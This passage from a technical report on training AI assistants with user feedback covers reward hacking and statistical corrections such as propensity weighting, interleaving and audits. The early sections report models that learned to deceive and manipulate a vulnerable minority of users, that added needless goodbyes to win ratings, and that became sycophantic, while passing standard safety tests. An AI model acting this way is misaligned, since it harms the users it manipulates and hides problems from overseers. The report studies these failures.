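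A hypothetical example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose 98% of users approve of cautious advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time. The other 2% approve of cautious advice 30% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time.

| Policy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Caution for everyone | 79.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement only for the 2% | 80.2% |

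A model that can't distinguish the two groups does best by being cautious with everyone. If it can distinguish them, the harmful policy gets the highest approval, and the company's average ratings improve only slightly.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's results on standard safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was. Using a language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task it led to a subtler problem, in which the model stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

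Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the changes. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful responses, the trained model scored no worse than the original. The tests didn't include conversations with the kind of user the model had learned to exploit.

The researchers designed the scenarios to encourage harmful behavior and instructed some of the simulated users to reward it. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are. There is some evidence that they exist, since Claude users who had adopted conspiracy theories gave those conversations above-average ratings. But a real company would also use other rewards, as Meta did, while the simulation used only user feedback.

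### How the problems came to light

The table compares the cases that produced unwanted behaviour. Tab isn't included because Cursor reported no exploits for it.

| Case | Signal and its weight | Safeguards | Unwanted behaviour | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant | Hearts, 0.1 or 0.3 | Helpfulness and safety rewards | Needless goodbyes | Reading responses and counting "bye" |
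| BlenderBot | Whether users replied, the only criterion | None beyond the chatbot's earlier training | More controversial replies | Checks for specific traits |
| Composer | Edits and users' responses, weights unpublished | Regression tests and monitoring | Broken tool calls, needless questions | For the questions, a fall in edits |
| GPT-4o | Thumbs, weight unpublished | Main reward, automated tests, A/B test, expert testers | Sycophancy | Testers' doubts, then public complaints |
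| Williams and colleagues' simulations | Simulated ratings, the only reward | Safety data or filtering in some runs | Lies and manipulation | Examining conversations like those used in training |

In these cases, developers found the problems by looking at something that the reward didn't measure. The feedback alone would not have revealed them, because users gave more hearts as the goodbyes became more common, and ChatGPT's users liked the sycophantic version in the A/B test.

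A low weight on user feedback seems to limit the damage. Han and colleagues saw obvious reward hacking only at a weight of 0.3, although "bye" was already nearly three times as common at 0.1. But weights from different companies aren't comparable, because a weight's effect also depends on the scale of the scores and on the other rewards.

### Why optimisation finds the gaps

All these methods make high-scoring responses more common, whether they score well because they are good or because of a flaw in the signal. Training moves the model toward the highest-scoring responses, and some of those scores no longer reflect quality.

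Repeated selection can turn a rare trick into a habit. Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain a trick that always gets the top score. The developer samples four responses to each prompt and trains the model to imitate the best one. The chance that at least one of the four contains the trick is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

If the new model uses the trick that often, the same calculation gives 15% after the second round, 47% after the third and 92% after the fourth. Real tricks don't win every time, and developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, so the change is normally slower and can happen without any single round looking alarming.

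Shapira and colleagues give a more general account. In the standard form of RLHF, ideal training changes the probability of each response as follows:

new probability = old probability × e^(*βr*) / average of e^(*βr*)

Here *r* is the response's reward, and *β* is again the strength of training. The average is over the starting model's responses to the same prompt. A trait becomes more common if responses with that trait have a higher average value of e^(*βr*) than those without it. This amounts to comparing their average rewards when *β* is small, but when *β* is large, a few responses with very high rewards can determine whether the trait becomes more common.

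A reward can therefore look safe in a mild test and fail under stronger training. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time. Every correction gets a reward of 1. Of the agreeing responses, 90% get 0, but 10% are so charming that they get 3. Corrections have the higher average reward, at 1 compared with 0.3. With a *β* of 0.5, training reduces agreement to 17%. With a *β* of 2, it increases agreement to 58%, because the factor e^(*βr*) is about 7 for a correction and about 400 for a charming agreement.

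Training cannot amplify agreement with false beliefs if the starting model never agrees with them. In practice, this offers limited protection, because a model trained over several rounds can learn behaviour that was extremely rare at the start, as Williams and colleagues' model did.

The problem can occur even when the signal is positively correlated with quality. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, yet raising the weight on hearts made the model less helpful. They attribute this to a limited training budget, in which more effort spent on hearts leaves less for helpfulness. The goodbyes suggest another reason. Most ways of earning a heart may also help the user, but training favours whichever raises the score most easily, and adding "bye" is easier than giving better advice.

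The same amplification can happen without user feedback. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' habit of using metaphors about creatures to a reward for "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The reward accidentally favoured those metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and mentions of goblins increased again. OpenAI could track this habit by searching for a few words, but that wouldn't work for flattery.

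## Which corrections carry over from search to AI assistants?

Corrections that rely on randomisation carry over fairly well, while those that rely on a ranked list mostly don't. Click corrections work because of five features of search, most of which assistants lack. In search, users see several results at once, the search engine controls where each one appears, results and positions recur, there are few options to choose from, and the aim is to predict what users themselves find relevant.

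A search page shows about ten results, so a click is also evidence about the results the user passed over. A chat assistant usually shows one response. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, point out that a product can't expect users to rate many outputs for the same request. A single response needs no correction for position bias, but the user has no other response to compare it with. The search corrections still apply to lists inside an assistant, such as a row of suggested questions.

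A search engine can also swap results to measure position bias. An assistant that shows a single response has nothing to swap, but the company can randomise other things, such as which model answers. Randomising the model avoids the bias that arises when users choose it themselves. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates it more favourably than other people would.

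Most click models need the same query to recur. Agarwal and colleagues point out that inverse propensity scoring (IPS) works without repeated queries. It still relies on repeated positions, though. Every results page has a third position, so a company can measure how often users look there and apply that rate to new queries. No feature as simple as position determines whether a user will react to a chat response, and almost every response is new.

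The number of options is also far larger for AI assistants than for search. A position correction for ten results needs ten examination rates. For a system with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and outputs of 100 tokens, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence count 30,000¹⁰⁰ possible outputs, a number with 448 digits. No log could contain feedback on more than a tiny fraction of them.

Finally, search researchers usually want to recover the user's own opinion. Oosterhuis defines relevance as the probability that a user prefers an item, so a correction that recovers preferences succeeds by definition. User preference is also a reasonable target for an assistant's tone or film recommendations, but it is a poor one for tax advice, where users may prefer the wrong answer.

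### Two different propensities

For an assistant, "propensity" can mean either the probability that the policy generated a response or the probability that the response received feedback. Correcting for one does not correct for the other.

| | Brief | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the assistant writes this kind | 20% | 80% |
| Answers | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Satisfied users | 1,400 (70%) | 4,000 (50%) |
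| Chance that a satisfied user taps thumbs-up | 2% | 4% |
| Thumbs-up | 28 | 160 |
| Divided by the chance of generation | 140 | 200 |
| Divided by the chance of feedback as well | 7,000 | 5,000 |

Long answers still seem better after the correction for generation. Only the last row gives the number of users who would be satisfied if all 10,000 received that kind of answer.

A language model computes the probability of each token as it writes, so a developer can record how likely a response was. But whether the response gets feedback depends on users, so the developer has to estimate that probability, as ImplicitRM tries to do. Morandi and Viswanathan start from a rough assumption about how reaction rates vary between topics. In their simulations, this brought the estimated share of good responses to within 4 to 13 percentage points of the truth. But when feedback is sparse, many combinations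 of response quality and reaction rates fit a topic's data equally well, so the result depends heavily on the starting assumption.

A reward model mainly needs the correction for the chance that a user gives feedback. It predicts how users will react to a given response, so it learns from the thumbs-up rate (1.4% for brief answers and 2% for long ones), not the total number of thumbs-up. The chance that the assistant generates each kind of answer affects how much evidence the log contains about that kind. Correcting for this chance becomes essential when a developer skips the reward model and uses the log directly to evaluate or train a new policy.

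### Learning from another policy's responses

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, study this direct use of logs. They call the data "bandit feedback", after the one-armed bandit, because a gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays out. Each record contains the input, the output, the feedback and the probability with which the old policy produced that output. The estimate for a new policy is then

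average of [feedback × P(output under new policy) / P(output under old policy)]

Suppose a new policy would give brief answers to 80% of the legal questions instead of 20%. Each brief answer in the log then gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each long one gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If every user had given honest feedback, the developer could estimate, without releasing the new policy, that it would satisfy (1,400 × 4) + (4,000 × 0.25) = 6,600 users, or 66%.

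The estimate is erratic for a policy that doesn't resemble the old one, so a developer who picks the policy with the best estimate may pick one that scored well by chance. Swaminathan and Joachims limit the weights and add a penalty for uncertain estimates. Their method outperformed earlier ones at assigning several labels to an item, a task with far fewer possible outputs than writing text.

For text, the weight of a response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the new policy is 2% more likely than the old one to write each token of a 200-token response, the weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If it is 2% less likely to write each token of another response of the same length, the weight is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.02. The first response then counts about 3,000 times as much as the second, although the policies differ by only 2% on each token. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026)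 notes that the variance of these weights grows exponentially with length.

The problem is just as severe in practice. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compared a model's first attempts at competition mathematics with the second attempts it wrote after receiving feedback. The logarithm of the probability ratio averaged 0.13 per token but 142 per response, which corresponds to a ratio of more than 10⁶¹. The paper concludes that weighting whole responses is infeasible.

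Developers have several ways to tame the weights, all of which give something up:

- **One weight per token.** *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) describes this as the practical approximation. It keeps the weights small but ignores whether the new policy would have written the text leading up to the token.
- **A running product.** *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) multiplies the ratios up to the current token and leaves out later ones. This avoids the bias and reduces the variance, but the weights near the end of a long response are still extreme.
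- **An average ratio.** Some methods use the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the example, this gives 1.02 to a 20-token response and a 200-token one alike, when the true weights are about 1.5 and 52.

Shen and colleagues instead reshape the weight of the whole response. If *W* is the true weight, a response with an above-average reward gets

adjusted weight = *W*² × e^(3(1 − *W*))

A weight of 1 stays at 1, a weight of 2 becomes about 0.2, and a weight of 52 becomes practically zero. Training therefore relies on responses that both policies are about equally likely to produce. The largest model trained this way averaged 70.0% on mathematics tests, compared with 59.1% for the best competing method.

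In those experiments, however, the old policy was only slightly older than the new one, and a program checked the answers. A company's log may come from a different model and contain feedback on only 1% of responses. Few of those responses would be ones that both models are likely to write, so there would be almost nothing left to learn from. Cursor avoids the problem by collecting new feedback on each version of its code-completion model.

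### Systems that always give their top answer

Translation services usually show only their model's most probable translation. That translation has a propensity of 1 and all others have 0, so the log contains no random variation. Swaminathan and Joachims warn that learning from such a log can fail even with unlimited data.

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, found that a system can learn from logged feedback even when the log has no random variation. They adapted a German-English translation system to transcripts of talks, using simulated feedback that measured how closely each translation matched a reference. Their best method raised the system's score from 22.8 to 24.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100. A log with random variation gave almost the same result,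 and a system tuned on the references scored 25.6. The researchers suggest that varied sentences make up for the missing randomness, since the same phrase can appear in many sentences and get different translations.

*Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) proves that the simplest training objective still goes wrong. Suppose the log contains translations of three sentences, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. If training maximises the sum of each reward times the translation's new probability, it makes all three more likely, including the bad one. Dividing by the sum of the probabilities fixes this, but the objective is then highest when the translation that earned 0.9 accounts for the whole sum, so training also suppresses the good one that earned 0.8.

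The solution is to train a model that estimates the reward of any translation, including those not in the log. Training can then move probability to other translations with high estimated rewards. A reward model does the same for an assistant, but its estimates are least reliable for responses unlike any in the log.

### What eBay's users taught a translation system

The simulated feedback was accurate and covered every translation. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tried similar methods on real feedback from eBay, which translated English product titles into Spanish. Shoppers who hovered over a title could see the original and rate the translation from one to five stars. The researchers had about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles.

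The shoppers' ratings were almost useless as evidence of quality. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings had a correlation of −0.05 with the shoppers'. The experts also agreed poorly with one another, so the task was hard. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues suspect that some shoppers were reacting to the photo, the product or the purchase as a whole.

| Training data | BLEU |
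|---|---|
| No eBay data | 28.4 |
| Star ratings used as rewards | 28.2 |
| Randomised ratings used as rewards | 28.2 |
| Logged translations with five stars, treated as correct | 34.4 |
| A random selection of logged translations, treated as correct | 34.2 |
| All logged translations, treated as correct | 34.5 |

Ratings from eBay shoppers did no better than random ones. Treating eBay's old translations as correct helped a great deal, but whether shoppers had liked them made no significant difference, so the system had apparently benefited from seeing text of the right kind. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the same methods worked with simulated feedback on product titles, which suggests that the ratings caused the failure.

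The researchers had more success with search behaviour. When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the researchers rewarded the words in it that also appeared in the query. In one example, a shopper searched for "candado" (padlock), but the translated title used "cerradura" (lock), so the title received only part of the reward.

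Training on about 160,000 such cases raised a measure of how well titles matched queries to 68.1%, compared with 63.2% for a system trained on the same translations without this reward. BLEU hardly changed (34.5 against 34.4), so most of the improvement was in what the reward measured. The researchers also had to combine the reward with ordinary training, because otherwise the system would have learned to write only query words.

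Propensity weighting could not have fixed the star ratings, because it can't add information about quality that the ratings lack. The shoppers' queries contained some of that information because shoppers had written what they wanted in their own words. For an AI assistant, the closest equivalent may be a follow-up message in which the user says what the response was missing.

### Correcting for a smaller choice

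A developer can avoid enormous weights by correcting for a simpler decision than the choice of every word. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that describes films to users. The language model is fixed, and the system chooses only which prompt to give it. If the old policy chose a prompt 10% of the time and the new one would choose it 40% of the time, the weight is 4, however long the description is. With many prompts the weights become large again, so the method also pools descriptions with similar meanings. The paper reports a fivefold increase in performance in an experiment with simulated users.

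Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, reduce a health coach's response to eight options, combining four tool choices with two styles. Their satisfaction estimate corrects for two propensities, the chance that the coach chose that option and the chance that the user rated the response. A policy of always using a tool had the highest average score but seemed to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence. The pilot had only seven users, who rated 80% of responses, so it shows how the calculation works but not whether it would work with ordinary users.

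Other methods depend on people's judgements of the old model's responses. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses rankings of several responses to the same prompt and weights the set as a whole, ignoring its order. This reduces the variance, but the main simulations had only seven possible responses per prompt. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) doesn't need response probabilities. It matches a new model's responses to labelled ones with similar meanings and uses the labels to correct automatic scores. It did better than the alternatives tested in the paper, but it can't help much if the new model writes responses unlike any in the labelled data.

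Jin and Syrgkanis show which data a company needs to compare models fairly. They combine a large log in which users chose their own model, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and new responses from each model to saved prompts. They prove that the experiment and the new responses are enough to determine how well each model would do on average. The large log only makes the estimate more precise, and no single way of using it was best in all their tests.

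The proof covers single exchanges, in which the saved prompt contains everything about the user that affects the response. It doesn't cover long conversations. The experiment has a score for every response, so a company whose users rarely give feedback would need another way to get those scores.

### Interleaving and side-by-side answers

Search companies can compare two rankers by interleaving, which mixes their results into one list and doesn't require estimating propensities. In one common version, a coin toss decides which ranker goes first in each round, and each adds its highest-ranked result that isn't already in the list. A click counts for the ranker that supplied the result. Neither ranker gets better positions on average, so position bias cancels out. Jagerman and colleagues describe an early online method that used interleaving to compare the current ranker with a slightly altered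 one, and moved towards the altered one if users preferred it.

An assistant can't alternate sentences from two responses without producing nonsense. The nearest equivalent to interleaving search results is to show two complete answers in random order, which also makes position bias cancel out over many comparisons. The answers need to be presented under otherwise equal conditions too. Copilot Arena showed both code completions at once, and Chi and colleagues repeated the first line of code in the top one so that both would look alike. They also selected each pair of models with a known probability, so a developer could correct for how often each pair appeared.

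Side-by-side answers demand more of users than interleaving does. An interleaved page looks like any other, so people click on it as usual, but two long answers take twice as long to read as one. Many people will ignore the second answer or decline to choose, so selection bias remains. Side-by-side comparison is also impractical for an agent that spends an hour changing someone's files. For such tasks, a company can randomly assign each user to one model and compare the outcomes.

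### Measuring the missing propensities

A company can find out how likely users are to volunteer feedback by requesting ratings at random. The system could draw a random number after each response and request a rating when the number falls in the lowest 0.1%. The draw must not depend on anything the user does, such as saying thanks or reaching the tenth message. It should also happen once per response, because drawing at random moments of the day would over-represent conversations that stay open for hours. Comparing the requested ratings with volunteered ones for the same kind of response gives the reaction rates missing from the log.

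Some users will ignore the request, but the company can learn about some of them by varying how prominent the request is. Suppose 20% of users answer a small request in the corner and 80% of them approve, while 60% answer one that covers the screen and 70% of them approve. Approving answers then come from 16% of users shown the small request and 42% of those shown the large one. The additional 40% who answer only the large request therefore have an approval rate of 26 / 40, or 65%. This assumes that anyone who answers the small request would also answer the large one, and that the interruption doesn't annoy people into giving lower ratings. The approval rate among the 40% who answer neither request is still unknown.

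The company can also randomise when it asks for feedback, asking some users immediately and others a week later. If similar people respond at both times, a difference between the groups would suggest that people change their minds once they have used the answer.

Ratings that users give on request measure satisfaction, so the company also needs experts to check a small random sample of responses for correctness. Suppose a reward model predicts that 82% of a million responses are correct. In an audited sample of 500, it predicts 80% and the experts find 68%. The model overestimates by 12 points, so the corrected figure for the whole log is 70%, give or take about four points. This correction has the same structure as a doubly robust estimator.

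A random audit of 500 conversations will usually miss problems that occur once in several thousand. The company can audit conversations flagged as suspicious at a higher rate and weight every audited conversation by one over its chance of selection. If it checks every flagged conversation and 1% of the others, each audited conversation from the unflagged group counts 100 times. This is ordinary IPS, and it works well here because the company chose the propensities itself.

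The table applies these conditions to each correction. The verdicts are for an assistant that normally shows one response at a time.

| Correction | Bias it addresses | Condition it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS for position | Users overlook lower items | A list with known examination rates | Does not carry over, except to lists inside an assistant |
| Affine correction | Users trust the top item | A list with known click rates for irrelevant items | Does not carry over |
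| Click models | Position, and clicks that end in disappointment | A list that users scan in a predictable way | Does not carry over |
| Interleaving | Position, when comparing two systems | Outputs that can be mixed | Does not carry over |
| Random order with a position term | Position in side-by-side answers | Two answers shown together | Carries over |
| Separate terms for display conditions | Effects of delay or button design | Conditions that vary independently of the response | Carries over with added data, from randomised displays |
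| Weighting by the chance of a whole response | The old policy's choice of words | Old and new policies that are nearly identical | Does not carry over to old logs |
| Weighting by the chance of a model, prompt or style | The old policy's choice among a few options | Known probabilities, all above zero | Carries over with added data, from randomised choices |
| Weighting by the chance of feedback | Who reacts, and to what | Reaction rates for each opinion and kind of response | Carries over with added data, from random requests for ratings |
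| Doubly robust estimation | Errors in predicted scores | Labels for a sample with known selection chances | Carries over with added data, from audits or random requests |
| Any reweighting of approval | The gap between satisfaction and correctness | Users who approve only of correct answers | Does not carry over |
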